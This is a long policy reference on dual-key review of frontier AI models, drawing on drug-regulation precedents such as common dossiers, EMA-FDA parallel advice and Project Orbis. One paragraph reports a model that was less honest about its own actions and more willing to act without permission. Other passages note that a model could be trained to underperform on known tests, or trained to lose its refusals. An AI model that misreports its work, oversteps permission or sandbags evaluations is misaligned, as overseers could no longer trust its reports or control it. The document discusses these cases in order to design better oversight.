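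The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release to customers. The people who hold the vetoes still work for OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in their decision. The dissent report would still be very useful to an outside reviewer because it would point to the weakest parts of the safety case.

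### What developers already have to write

Several laws now require developers to document their safety work. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report on their models, and it has inspired similar laws in Illinois and New York (the RAISE Act). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

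The last column of the table uses OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework as an example of a developer's own rules.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | OpenAI's own framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models, usually above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar to California | No fixed computing threshold |
| Company-wide safety plan | Full plan to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed | Published | Published | Published |
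| Report on each model | Sent to the AI Office | Published | Similar to California | Published at launch |
| Severe harm | Four named risks, with no single casualty figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Similar to California | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Manipulation of the public | One of the four named risks | Not listed | Not listed | Not a tracked category |
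| Use inside the company | No separate report | Regular summaries of the risk to the state | Similar to California | Covered by safety reviews |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Set by internal procedures |

The safety plans and model reports overlap most, and OpenAI already writes them once for two legal systems. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet both the Californian law and the EU code. The document serves as the company's "Frontier AI Framework" in California and as the public summary of its "Safety & Security Framework" in Europe. A model report under the EU code is called a transparency report in California. An American and an Irish OpenAI company take legal responsibility, but both use the same risk tiers.

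The thresholds for severe harm differ far more. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas its legal framework counts a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A safety case written to the company's own standard could therefore leave out an attack that killed 200 people, which a Californian official would want to know about. The company's standard may also change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules.

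In these documents, the developer explains a decision it has already made or is about to make. They are not applications for approval, and a company can comply without persuading any official that the model is safe. A dossier for a dual-key review would need the same information, plus a safety case written to persuade the reviewers.

### A common core and local annexes

The layout below is original to this reference. It combines the CTD's division into common and regional parts with the four parts of a safety case. No regulator or standards body has adopted it.

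| Part of the file | Contents | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Core: identity | A digital fingerprint of the weights, the training computation, standing instructions, tools and safeguards | Both |
| Core: safety case | Scope, claims, arguments, and the developer's confidence in each | Both |
| Core: evidence | Test methods, settings, code, full logs and human trials | Both, with limits on some items |
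| Core: protection | Containment, monitoring, and security for the weights | Both, with the most sensitive details on site |
| Core: dissent | The internal dissent report and the developer's reply | Both |
| Core: changes | A dated list of changes to the model or its safeguards | Both |
| Annex: legal standard | Why the core evidence meets that reviewer's definition of acceptable risk | One |
| Annex: setting | Languages, users and local law, or cross-border risks for the international body | One |
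| Annex: administration | The responsible company, contacts and reporting deadlines | One |

The risk threshold belongs in the annexes because two reviewers can accept the same measurements and still set different limits. But the core evidence would have to cover the stricter limit, or the stricter reviewer would need a second file. In the example above, the core would have to assess attacks that killed 50 people, even if the other reviewer considered only attacks that killed thousands.

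New evidence about the model's behaviour should always go into the core. If the national regulator asks for another hacking test and the developer puts the result in that regulator's annex, the international body could approve the model without seeing a test that the national regulator considered necessary. Each annex should hold only material that the other reviewer doesn't need, such as a list of local contacts.

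A shared core would save the most work if both reviewers also accepted the same measurement methods. Joint tests by AI safety institutes have shown that agreeing on a test's settings does not settle what its results mean. The CTD has similar limits, but companies still use it because answering a few regional questions takes less work than preparing a new file.

### Where an AI model differs from a drug

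Reviewers who approve one version of a model cannot assume that the next will be at least as safe. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter post by thezvi that quotes *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests of whether a model acts as people want. The newer model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission, and OpenAI cancelled its release.

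Buhl and colleagues suggest building a margin into the case. Their example allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for further training using about 10% of the original computation. Beyond that, the developer must write a new case. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the computing allowance would be 10²⁵ FLOP, equal to the EU's threshold for an entire new model. A limit based on computation would also miss small changes with large effects, such as a short round of training that removes the model's refusals. The core should therefore require an update after any change in dangerous abilities or safeguards, however little computation it took.

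OpenAI says it will update its EU model report if something materially undermines the grounds for considering the model's risks acceptable, such as a serious incident or further training that changes the model's abilities. It will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but does not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. A company that releases models quickly could use that exception often. If the international body allowed the exception and the national regulator did not, the two would soon have different versions of the core. They would need to share one list of events that require an update and receive each update on the same date.

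A drug trial fixes the dose in advance, but a model's abilities depend on how users prompt it and which tools they give it. OpenAI therefore treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. A claim that a model cannot cause harm requires an upper bound, so a low score supports the claim only if the testers tried hard to get a higher one. The core should record their effort, including the hours spent, the tools supplied and the prompts that failed, along with the code a second reviewer would need to try better methods.

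Low scores can also be misleading if the test is too short. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper Anthropic published on 13 November 2026, which argues that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real conversations. A user can gradually change the context until the model gives help it refused at the start. The evidence would therefore need to include long conversations as well as single questions, and both reviewers should be able to run their own conversations.

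A drug company has trial results when it applies for approval, but a developer that needs permission to start a training run has no finished model to test. Medicines regulators sometimes approve drugs on early evidence, and *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries* (Franco, Jain and colleagues, 2022) lists the conditions. The EU's conditional approval lasts a year and can be renewed while the company gathers the missing data. Australia's lasts two years at first, with full trial data due within six years. In the United States, the FDA can withdraw a drug if later studies do not confirm its benefit.

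Temporary drug approvals give AI reviewers a model for a time-limited permit, but they start from much more evidence than a developer would have before a training run. Switzerland, for instance, requires full quality and non-clinical information along with promising results in people. The file for a training run would have to consist mostly of forecasts based on smaller models, plans for containing and monitoring the new model, and the conditions under which the developer would stop.

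The developer could gather more evidence before a large run by doing smaller ones. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it checked its safeguards with smaller-scale training and tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Reviewers could ask for the same before granting a permit. But abilities may appear only at full scale, so the permit should also require tests at set points during the run.

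The file would grow in stages. Some cancer-drug companies already submit their files this way through the FDA's Real-Time Oncology Review, which accepts finished parts before the rest are ready. Algorri and colleagues explain that companies can send factory details first, because inspections take a long time to plan, and stability data later. An AI developer could send its containment and monitoring plans before training, interim test results during the run, and the complete safety case before release. If reviewers had to answer at each stage, the developer might have to leave expensive chips idle while it waited. Reviewers would then need short deadlines for the interim stages and a clear list of results that would stop the run.

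### Evidence that one reviewer may not see

Drug regulators routinely read trade secrets. The EU lets the maker of an active ingredient split its file into a part the drug company can see and a part only regulators can see. Companies trust this arrangement because regulators have long experience protecting such files, and because a thief could not immediately make and sell the drug from the papers alone. Losing a copy of a model's weights is more dangerous, because whoever steals it has the whole model.

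The following division is a suggestion that matches each item's sensitivity to a form of access.

| Item | Access | Cost to a reviewer with less access |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case, test methods and summary scores | Both reviewers receive copies | Very little |
| Full logs of dangerous-capability tests | Both read them in a secure room | Slower work, with no copy to check later |
| Questions from biological or hacking tests | Each keeps its own, and shares them only if both governments agree | It may not know why two scores differ |
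| Results that depend on classified nuclear information | One government only | It must trust the other's conclusion |
| Training methods and source code | Both inspect them on site | Less time, and no later reanalysis |
| Weights | They stay with the developer, and both reviewers run tests there | It depends on the developer's computers |

Each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. If each site had a 1% chance of theft in a year (an invented figure), storing copies with the developer and both reviewers would raise the chance of at least one theft to about 3%. OpenAI's framework protects unreleased weights with encryption, approval by several people and detailed logs, and every reviewer that held a copy would need equally strong protection. Testing at the developer's site avoids the extra copies, but reviewers would have to check the model's fingerprint each time to confirm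 they were testing the version in the file. They should also be able to retrain a copy to remove its refusals, since a thief or a determined user might do the same, and to test the model with questions that the developer cannot read.

Scores from dangerous-capability tests need different treatment from the logs behind them. A score contains little that an attacker could use, but a log may contain working instructions for an attack. Both reviewers could therefore keep the scores in their own offices and read the logs only in a secure room. Tests for nuclear risks are harder to share because, as OpenAI notes, some of the necessary information is classified. An international body without access to that information could only accept a national government's conclusion on that risk or refuse to approve the model.

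A developer could also abuse the distinction between trade secrets and safety evidence by labeling an embarrassing result a trade secret, so the reviewers should decide what the label covers. A company that wants to withhold a training method could show that the method has no bearing on any claim in the safety case. Otherwise, at least one person from each reviewing body should be able to examine it.

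Medicines regulators accept some gaps of this kind. According to Algorri and colleagues, partners in Project Orbis learn the outcome of a factory inspection but do not receive the report. They know whether the factory passed, but not how close it came to failing or what the inspectors did not check. Redacted assessment reports leave similar gaps.

Restricting a reviewer's access does more harm when the hidden evidence would have revealed more flaws. Suppose again that each reviewer misses a dangerous flaw 10% of the time, but that 40% of such flaws are visible only in evidence that the second reviewer cannot see. The second reviewer will miss all of those and 10% of the rest, or 46% overall. Both reviewers will then miss a flaw 4.6% of the time, compared with 1% if both saw all the evidence. The second review would still help, since the first reviewer alone would miss 10%.

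A developer's consent is not enough to share everything in the file. Drug companies sign letters that let regulators exchange their applications, and an AI company could do the same for its own trade secrets. But it could not authorize the release of a government's classified results, or overrule a home government that wanted to see the model first, as in the dispute of autumn 2026. The states that created a dual-key rule would have to agree in advance which items a government could withhold, and whether the international body could refuse a model because items were withheld.

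## Advice before the evidence is gathered: the FDA and EMA

A common file helps only if the evidence in it satisfies both reviewers. If a developer finishes its tests and then learns that one reviewer wanted a different test, it has to start again. Since 2005, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) have offered drug companies parallel scientific advice so that they can find out earlier. A company asks both agencies the same questions about its planned studies. The agencies discuss the questions with each other, and each then gives its own answer, without approving anything at this stage.

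Most companies still consult one agency and then the other, so they prepare two packages with nearly identical questions and have to explain the first agency's opinion to the second. Sandra Kweder of the FDA's Europe office said companies often explain it inaccurately (Eglovitch 2022, *FDA, EMA tout benefits of parallel scientific advice program*).

### From one request to two sets of advice

Under EMA and FDA's *General Principles EMA-FDA Parallel Scientific Advice (Human Medicinal Products)* (2021), the company sends both agencies a single letter describing the product, listing its questions, and explaining what it hopes to gain from a joint discussion. The company must also authorise the agencies to exchange all relevant information, including trade secrets. Either agency can decline. If both accept, the company writes one briefing package for both, and the timetable starts when EMA confirms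 that the package is complete.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | EMA validates the package, and the FDA receives the same version |
| 15–25 | Each agency discusses the questions internally |
| 30–34 | The FDA sends EMA its preliminary comments, and EMA sends the FDA a list of issues |
| 35 | The two agencies meet without the company, then each sends it written preliminary feedback |
| 65 | The company meets both agencies together for 90 minutes |
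| 75 | EMA issues its advice letter |
| 95 | The FDA issues its final minutes |

Each agency puts its opinion in writing before the meeting on day 35, which makes it harder for one to gradually adopt the other's view. The company then has about a month to respond to the preliminary feedback, and might clarify a point or propose a study that would meet both agencies' requirements. At the end, it receives a separate document from each agency. The agencies try to give similar advice but do not promise to, and each can still reach a different decision when the company applies for approval.

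The agencies also offer a lighter version called consultative advice. The company consults one agency and notifies the other, which can send a few experts to the meetings but comments only on the main issues. Only the first agency gives written advice.

Eglovitch describes a case, presented by Thorsten Vetter of EMA, in which a company could not recruit enough children for a late-stage trial of a drug for inflammatory bowel disease. Through the joint procedure, the company got both agencies to agree on a complex trial design that it could run in several countries. If the agencies insisted on different trials for a rare childhood disease, there might not be enough patients for both.

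### What the agencies' own review found

Thor, Vetter and colleagues (2023), in *EMA-FDA Parallel Scientific Advice*, reviewed every request for parallel advice from 2017 to 2021. Companies made 37 requests and the agencies accepted 26. Four companies then withdrew or never sent a package, which left 22 completed procedures, between four and seven a year. EMA began 3,578 scientific advice procedures of all kinds in those five years, according to figures in Gravanis (2025), *Updates from EMA on scientific advice*, so the 22 parallel procedures equalled about 0.6% of that number.

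Of the 11 requests the agencies refused, four came too early, for example before the company had discussed the product with the FDA. Another four involved a medical device, which EMA did not then cover in this procedure, though it has since dropped the restriction. The agencies refused the other three for various reasons.

Thor and colleagues also timed the seven procedures accepted in 2020:

- The agencies took an average of 13 days to accept a request.
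- Preparing and validating the package took 67 days on average, with a range of 47 to 93. The company largely controls this stage.
- The agencies' review took an average of 79 days in six of the seven cases. The seventh took 105 days because it ran into EMA's August recess.

These averages add up to about 159 days, or a little over five months. Vetter said at the 2022 webinar that consulting one agency takes about as long. A company that consulted the two in turn would therefore wait 10 to 12 months. Sending separate requests to both in the same week would save nearly as much time as the parallel procedure, but the company would have to prepare for two meetings and would not hear the agencies discuss their differences.

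The review contains much less about whether the advice was any good. Staff who oversee the programme at the two agencies wrote it, and they call the outcomes "remarkably productive and positive" but also "not easy to quantify". They say joint meetings commonly bring the agencies' advice closer together, but they don't count how often. They did not check whether companies that took part later ran fewer trials, won approval more often or got the same decision from both agencies. A simple comparison with other companies would also be misleading, because companies that choose the procedure tend to have unusually difficult products.

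### Why so few companies ask

Low uptake has been a problem from the start. In the programme's early years, some companies feared that unfavourable joint advice could close both markets to them, and the agencies considered ending the programme, according to Generics Bulletin's *FDA-EMA Pilot Could Further Push Global Generic Harmonization* (2021). A company that receives unfavourable advice from the FDA alone can still seek approval in Europe, but joint advice may expose each agency to the other's doubts.

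*Recent update of the guidance for Parallel EMA/FDA scientific advice* (Vetter, 2017) gives a longer list of EMA's explanations: lack of awareness, perceived problems with the process, a preference for talking to each agency separately, and the level of agreement between the agencies. The agencies rewrote their principles that year and added consultative advice. Companies still complained that the procedure was slow and unpredictable, but officials said recent data did not support this, according to Citeline's *US FDA And EMA Officials Work To Boost Interest*. The 2020 timings mostly support the officials, although they come from only seven cases. Generics Bulletin reported that Celgene waited nearly five months just to reach the joint meeting about its drug Zeposia.

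Cost may also deter some companies, because EMA charges for scientific advice and the FDA does not. A June 2024 column in Contract Pharma put EMA's fee at between €53,600 and €107,300. New fee rules took effect in January 2025, and the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2022)721* (2022) list €98,400 for the broadest kind of request. The joint procedure does not change the fee, so the fee matters mainly to companies that would otherwise have consulted only the FDA.

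The numbers have stayed low. EMA said in its *Highlight report from the 15th Industry Stakeholder Platform on Research and Development* (2026) that it would survey drug companies because so few were applying. Interim results presented in July showed that companies strongly supported cooperation between the agencies and wanted it to be more efficient, more transparent and better coordinated, according to EMA's *Highlight report from the 16th Industry Stakeholder Platform on Research and Development* (2026). EMA gave no percentages, and it is still discussing possible changes with the FDA.

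Companies are still interested in advice itself. EMA started 479 advice procedures of all kinds in the first half of 2026, up from 385 a year earlier and the most in any first half-year (Gravanis, 2026, *Updates from EMA on scientific advice*). The high volume delayed some of them. Industry groups have proposed changes to EMA's briefing template that would make it easier to use one document for both agencies. EMA plans to test faster advice in early 2027 for a few narrow questions within a single scientific field.

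### The pilot for complex generics

In September 2021, the agencies extended parallel advice to complex generics, which are copies of drugs that are hard to copy or to test against the original. Uptake was even lower, with only two requests after nearly two years, according to Pink Sheet's *Complex Generic Sponsors Not Using US FDA-EMA Parallel Scientific Advice Program*. Contract Pharma's columnist still counted two in June 2024. Sarah Ibrahim of the FDA's generics office writes that both applicants completed the procedure (Ibrahim, *CDER’s OGD and EMA’s Parallel Scientific Advice Pilot Program for Complex Generics*).

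Ibrahim reports that other companies worried that the agencies might give conflicting advice that would require more testing, that the agencies would not be bound by their advice, and that company secrets might be disclosed. She calls these worries misperceptions because the two applicants did not have those problems, but two cases are too few to show that. The worry about non-binding advice is also correct under the rules, since neither agency commits itself.

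A legal difference probably deterred companies more than any of these. The maker of a generic must usually show that its drug behaves in the body like the original to win approval. The United States and the EU each require a comparison with the original sold in their own market, even where the two are the same product. A company may therefore have to run two studies whatever the agencies say in the joint meeting. Jutta Amersdorffer of Sandoz, a generics company, told Pink Sheet that the worst case was two studies in patients. The Contract Pharma columnist, a consultant to drug companies, named this rule and EMA's fee as the two main reasons firms stayed away.

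The agencies can change their scientific opinions after a discussion, but they cannot waive rules set by law. Two regulators reviewing frontier AI would have the same difficulty wherever a statute sets the threshold or the testing method. They could still tell the developer about conflicting rules early enough for it to plan one study that meets both.

### Asking two reviewers before a training run

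Regulators reviewing AI are likely to disagree most when the evidence is thin, and before a training run it consists mainly of forecasts. Drug regulators often disagree at a comparable stage. Hanaizi, Kweder and colleagues (2022), in *Considering Global Development*, studied two schemes that give extra support to promising drugs, the FDA's breakthrough therapy designation and EMA's PRIME. Between 2016 and 2020, companies asked both agencies to admit the same product for the same disease in 151 cases, and the agencies reached different results in 58 of them.

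| Reason for the 58 different results | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agencies interpreted the same data differently | 34 |
| The schemes had different rules | 13 |
| The company submitted different data | 7 |
| Patients in the two regions had different treatments available | 4 |

A shared file would have helped directly with only the seven cases in which the data differed. In seven cancer cases where the data were the same, the FDA said yes and EMA said no every time. They disagreed about questions such as how much data was enough and whether the effect measured in an early trial meant anything for patients. A company can ask the agencies about all of these before it designs the trial.

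No government has set up parallel advice for AI, and the international reviewer would first have to exist. If it did, a developer planning a large training run could send it and the national regulator one package. This would contain the planned computation, results from smaller models, a draft safety case with spaces for the missing results, and the proposed tests. The reviewers would then comment on three matters:

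- **Which dangerous capabilities to test.** One reviewer might want tests of whether the model can manipulate public opinion, while the other considers only weapons and hacking.
- **What thresholds to use.** The reviewers might accept the same hacking test but set different scores at which the developer must add safeguards.
- **What evidence would count.** One might accept automated tests where the other wants a trial with people.

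The FDA and EMA might have rejected such a request as too early. They prefer a company to have begun talks with the FDA first, so that everyone has a starting point. An AI developer has no product before training, but its previous model could provide that starting point.

Suppose the developer plans a larger version of model M's trial, in which novices attempted a harmless biology task with or without the model. The two reviewers disagree about which tools the control group should have. The national regulator would allow today's public AI models, because an attacker can already use them. The international body would allow only the tools of 2021, the baseline in OpenAI's framework. It argues that otherwise each new model will look harmless compared with the last one, even if the danger grows a little with every release. Both reviewers will accept a model only if it raises the success rate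 by no more than eight percentage points.

In these invented results, each group has 400 people.

| Group | Successes | Rate | New model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 20 | 5% | 10 points |
| Today's public models | 56 | 14% | 1 point |
| New model | 60 | 15% | |

The 95% confidence interval for the new model's advantage over today's models runs from about −4 to +6 points, so the national regulator would be satisfied. The interval for its advantage over the tools of 2021 runs from about +6 to +14 points, with a best estimate above the limit, so the international body would probably refuse. Both have read the data correctly, but the national regulator is asking how much this release adds to the existing danger, while the international body is asking how much danger there now is.

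Without early advice, the developer might test the new model only against today's models and learn of the other question after applying. It could not add a 2021 group later, because the new recruits might differ from the old ones. It would have to run a second trial with two new groups, bringing the total to 1,600 people and delaying the finished model. If it had known beforehand, it could have run one trial with three groups and 1,200 people.

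The larger gain is that the developer could still change the model. Before training, it could remove some of the most dangerous biology from the training data, which is usually easier than making a finished model forget it. It could also plan to offer the model only to approved laboratories, or decide that the run was not worth the cost if the international body was likely to refuse. The reviewers would gain too, because at their own meeting they might agree to ask every developer for both comparisons, even if they still disagreed about which one should be decisive.

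Early advice also has risks. A developer that knows the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them, so the reviewers should discuss the kind of test and the threshold but keep the questions secret. An official who recommended a trial design may be reluctant to criticise it a year later, which is a reason to give the final review to different staff. If the two reviewers agree on a test plan that overlooks a danger, neither is likely to find it afterwards, so each should be free to add its own tests in the final review.

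Companies would probably prefer binding advice. But a model can turn out to have abilities that nobody forecast, and reviewers who had promised to accept a fixed set of tests might then be unable to ask about those abilities. As a compromise, each reviewer could state which findings would make it change its advice.

Time could be a bigger difficulty. Developers may start frontier runs only once or twice a year, so a five-month procedure would take up much of the gap between them. In medicines, preparing and validating the package takes a little over two of those months, and an AI developer that had already written a safety case for its last model could probably do this faster. Reviewers could also answer narrow questions on a shorter timetable, as EMA hopes to do with its pilot in 2027.

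Some of the reasons drug companies avoid the procedure would matter less for frontier AI. The few companies that train frontier models would know about it, and a €100,000 fee would be tiny compared with the cost of a training run. Under a dual-key rule, companies would also have less reason to fear losing both markets at once. A drug company can sell in Europe without the FDA's approval, so it takes a risk by letting the agencies compare doubts. An AI developer that needed both approvals could not release its model if either reviewer refused, so it would do better to hear the objection before paying for the training.

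## Reviewing at the same time: Project Orbis

Parallel advice ends before a company applies for approval. Once the trial results are in, the company decides where to apply first, and makers of important cancer drugs have usually chosen the United States. In *Reflections on 25 Years of Global Oncology*, Pazdur (2025) recalls that Canada and Australia received these applications months or years after the FDA did, and sometimes never received them. Pazdur headed the FDA's Oncology Center of Excellence at the time. The delays also caused trouble for the FDA, because companies usually have to test a new cancer drug against the best existing treatment, and they cannot easily do that worldwide if some countries have not yet approved that treatment.

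In May 2019 the FDA started Project Orbis with the Australian and Canadian regulators, so that companies would apply to all three at about the same time.

### From nomination to national decisions

The FDA's reviewers can recommend a drug for the scheme, for example because its results are impressive or patients have few alternatives. A company can also put forward its own drug. Partner regulators can make proposals too, but the FDA coordinates the selection, according to MHRA's *Project Orbis*, the guidance from Britain's medicines regulator. FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions* and HSA's *Project Orbis*, a page from Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, describe the steps that follow:

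1. The company gives the FDA a global submission plan, which sets out where and when it intends to apply.
2. The FDA shares the plan with its partners and asks who wants to take part. Each partner considers its own staffing and medical needs, and can decline.
3. The FDA tells the company which regulators have accepted. The company decides how many of them to apply to.
4. The company authorises the exchange of its data with each of those regulators, and applies to each one separately.
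5. The regulators discuss the evidence on regular calls.
6. Each regulator completes its own review and makes its own decision, on its own timetable.

The company signs a separate authorisation letter for each agency. The template on the FDA's *Project Orbis* page covers any data or information about the application, so the company does not choose item by item what the regulators may exchange. Each letter covers only one application, so the company must sign new letters if it later wants approval to use the same drug against another cancer. A company can also sign a letter for a country that is not reviewing the drug. The FDA can then send that country's regulator a lightly redacted copy of its review, which helps if the company applies there later.

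The regulators try not to ask the company the same thing twice. Each one shares its draft questions with the others for comment before sending them to the company's local office. If the questions are urgent, it shares them shortly after sending them. The company sends its answers to every regulator that has the application. It may still receive questions from several agencies, because nobody merges them into a single list.

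Pazdur stresses that the FDA still does its entire review itself. It shares its data analysis with its partners, partly through the Assessment Aid, a document that the company and the regulator both write. It can also approve a drug while the company is still answering another country's questions.

The three founding regulators first used the scheme in September 2019, to review a combination of Keytruda and Lenvima for cancer of the womb lining. They decided at the same time, but each wrote its own label, and Canada approved a slightly different use. One of their aims was to find out where their reviewers differed.

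A later case suggests how well the scheme can work at its best. Seagen, a biotechnology company, applied to five regulators within 30 days for approval of its breast cancer drug Tukysa. The FDA approved the drug about four months after the application, in April 2020, and the other four regulators followed within another four months. Algorri and colleagues report that, according to Tao Li of Seagen, who spoke on a panel, reviews outside the United States took about half as long as they otherwise would have, though this is one company's account of one drug.

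### Types A, B and C

Partners join at different stages. The FDA sorts applications into three types, and the table is based on its information sheet *Project Orbis* (2023).

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the partner receives the application | Within a month of the FDA | More than a month after the FDA | Any time after the FDA |
| FDA shares its reviews | Yes | Yes | Yes |
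| Calls between all the regulators | Yes | Yes | No |
| Partner attends the FDA's review meetings | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Review at the same time as the FDA's | Expected | Possible | Unlikely |
| Decision at nearly the same time | Possible | No | No |

Britain's MHRA also counts an application as Type B if its decision and the FDA's come more than three months apart. It calls Type C "Written Report Only" and uses that label when the FDA has already decided.

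Type C is therefore mainly information-sharing after an FDA approval. It is also the most common type, according to *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025). Pazdur's explanation is that many agencies lack the staff to keep up with the FDA, so they wait for its approval and use its reviews to help reach their own decisions.

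Switzerland seems to be an exception. Its regulator, Swissmedic, received 68 Orbis applications between 2020 and June 2024, of which 35 appear to have been Type A, 12 Type B and 21 Type C, according to slides by Swissmedic's Eiman Atiek (*Project Orbis*). Any total for "Orbis approvals" includes both drugs that several regulators reviewed together and drugs that one regulator reviewed first and others read about later.

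### Members and approvals

Singapore and Switzerland joined in December 2019, Brazil in May 2020, the United Kingdom in January 2021 and Israel in July 2021. Japan became the ninth member on 10 September 2026, after four years as an observer, according to the Japanese news report *抗がん剤審査の国際枠組み「Project Orbis」に日本が正式参加* ("Japan formally joins Project Orbis, the international framework for reviewing cancer drugs") (春夏冬, 2026). The EMA was an observer in 2025.

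Japan hopes that Orbis will reduce the number of foreign drugs that never reach its patients. A government survey found 28 medicines that American or European regulators had approved between January 2021 and March 2023 but that no company had begun to develop for Japan two years later. Ten were for cancer patients, but the survey placed only two of those in its highest priority group and judged that six were unnecessary or had Japanese equivalents at least as good. 春夏冬 points out that patients do not need all of the missing drugs. A long submission gap may do little harm when the country already has a good alternative.

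In the first year the regulators received 60 applications (Franco and colleagues) and granted 38 approvals (Smart & Biggar, *First year of Project Orbis leads to 38 approvals of cancer therapies*). By early September 2024 the FDA had approved 101 applications through the scheme, and at least one other country had approved 88 of them. Canada had approved 70 and Australia 64. About a third were for new drugs, and most of the others extended an existing drug to new patients. In July 2025 Pazdur reported 633 applications for 79 products, or about eight for each product. Presumably the number is so high because a company files separately with each regulator and for each new use.

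Slawther's *Project Orbis* (2025) reported that annual UK approvals through the scheme had fallen since 2022, although the MHRA still promoted it as a faster route to market.

### Most of the saving comes from applying earlier

Swissmedic and Geneva University Hospital studied the scheme's first two years in Switzerland. Swissmedic's *Project Orbis* (2024) summarises the study, which compared 31 applications made through Orbis in 2020 and 2021 with 41 cancer-drug applications made outside it. The submission gap is the time between applying to the FDA and applying to Swissmedic. Review time is the time from the Swiss application to the Swiss decision.

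| Median days | Orbis | Outside Orbis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission gap | 33 | 168 | 135 |
| Review time | 235.5 | 314 | 78.5 |
| Sum of the two | 268.5 | 482 | 213.5 |

Earlier applications account for 135 of the 213.5 days, or about 63%, and faster reviews account for the rest. The regulators also agreed slightly more often on new drugs reviewed through Orbis.

The percentage is only approximate, because the median gap and the median review time do not necessarily add up to the median total time. For example, three applications could have gaps of 0, 30 and 300 days and reviews of 300, 200 and 100 days, respectively. The median gap is 30 days and the median review is 200, which add up to 230. But the total times are 300, 230 and 400 days, with a median of 300. This could matter in practice if regulators that receive an application late can also review it faster, because they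 have the FDA's finished report.

Skerritt and colleagues give comparable figures for six regulators, using data from the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a research organisation. Two of the three authors work for the drug company Eli Lilly, which stands to gain from faster approvals. The first two columns are theirs, and the last two are simple sums with the same weakness as the Swiss total.

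| Regulator | Days saved by applying earlier | Days saved in review | Sum | Share from applying earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 395 | 23 longer | 372 | All |
| Switzerland | 233 | 120 | 353 | 66% |
| Canada | 165 | 77 | 242 | 68% |
| Singapore | 39 | 94 | 133 | 29% |
| Israel | 75 | 2 longer | 73 | All |
| Brazil | 90 | 50 longer | 40 | All |

In five of the six countries, most or all of the time saved came from earlier applications. Australia gained more than any other country even though its reviews took longer. Singapore was the exception, because its reviews became much faster while companies applied only slightly earlier.

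The Swiss figures in this table are larger than Swissmedic's own, probably because the two studies cover different years and drugs. In both studies, about two-thirds of the saving comes from earlier applications, which makes the 63% figure more credible.

The gap has also stayed short. Smart & Biggar put the median gap across all partners at 0.6 months in the first year. Atiek's slides give a median of 32 days for the 68 Swiss applications up to June 2024, with 58 days for new drugs and 30 days for new uses of existing ones. The median was 151 days for all the new drugs in Atiek's comparison group, which Swissmedic approved between 2019 and 2023.

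Skerritt and colleagues do not explain why reviews took longer in Australia, Brazil and Israel. Perhaps a regulator reviewing alongside the FDA has to wait for the FDA's analysis or join extra meetings, while one that starts later can read the finished report. Similar evidence and reasoning do not guarantee a faster review either. *FDA first to global follow-on*, a study of expedited cancer approvals, found five Australian decisions that fully matched the FDA's in pathway, trials and analysis. Their median review time was 394 days, compared with 382 for the other Australian approvals. The study covered only 18 Australian approvals, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but it does not suggest that matching the FDA shortened reviews.

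Comparisons between countries are harder still, because regulators count time differently. Swissmedic's clock keeps running while a company prepares its answers. Australia's target of 150 working days for priority medicines excludes that time, according to *Regulatory Reform Outcomes and Accelerated Regulatory Pathways for New Prescription Medicines* (Yoffe, Liu and colleagues, 2022). The table avoids this problem by comparing each regulator's Orbis reviews with its other reviews of cancer drugs.

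There is some evidence that members get drugs sooner than they would outside the scheme. Gassanova, Leong and Macaulay (2025), in *Global Collaboration Post-Brexit*, examined 21 drugs that the MHRA approved through international schemes, 17 of them through Orbis. The British approvals came an average of 54 days before the EMA's. The EMA has its own procedures and is not a full member of Orbis, so the study cannot separate the effect of Orbis from other differences between the two regulators.

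Faster approval does not always mean that patients get a drug sooner. *Assessing the Opportunity for an Accelerated Access Pathway* (Lau, Mitha and Wills, 2026) followed drugs that Health Canada approved in 2022. Ontario took an average of 604 days after approval to start paying for Orbis drugs and 625 days for other priority drugs. In October 2025 the province began a faster funding scheme for some Orbis drugs, and the first nine took an average of 229 days. That reduction is much larger than the 77 days that Orbis reviews saved in Canada.

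### How much is due to the choice of drugs

Regulators would probably have reviewed many Orbis drugs quickly anyway, because the FDA generally expects them to qualify for priority review, which is for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. The FDA's median review time was 215 days for Orbis drugs and 240 for other cancer drugs. Skerritt and colleagues attribute the difference to priority review rather than to Orbis, since coordinating the scheme gives the FDA more work.

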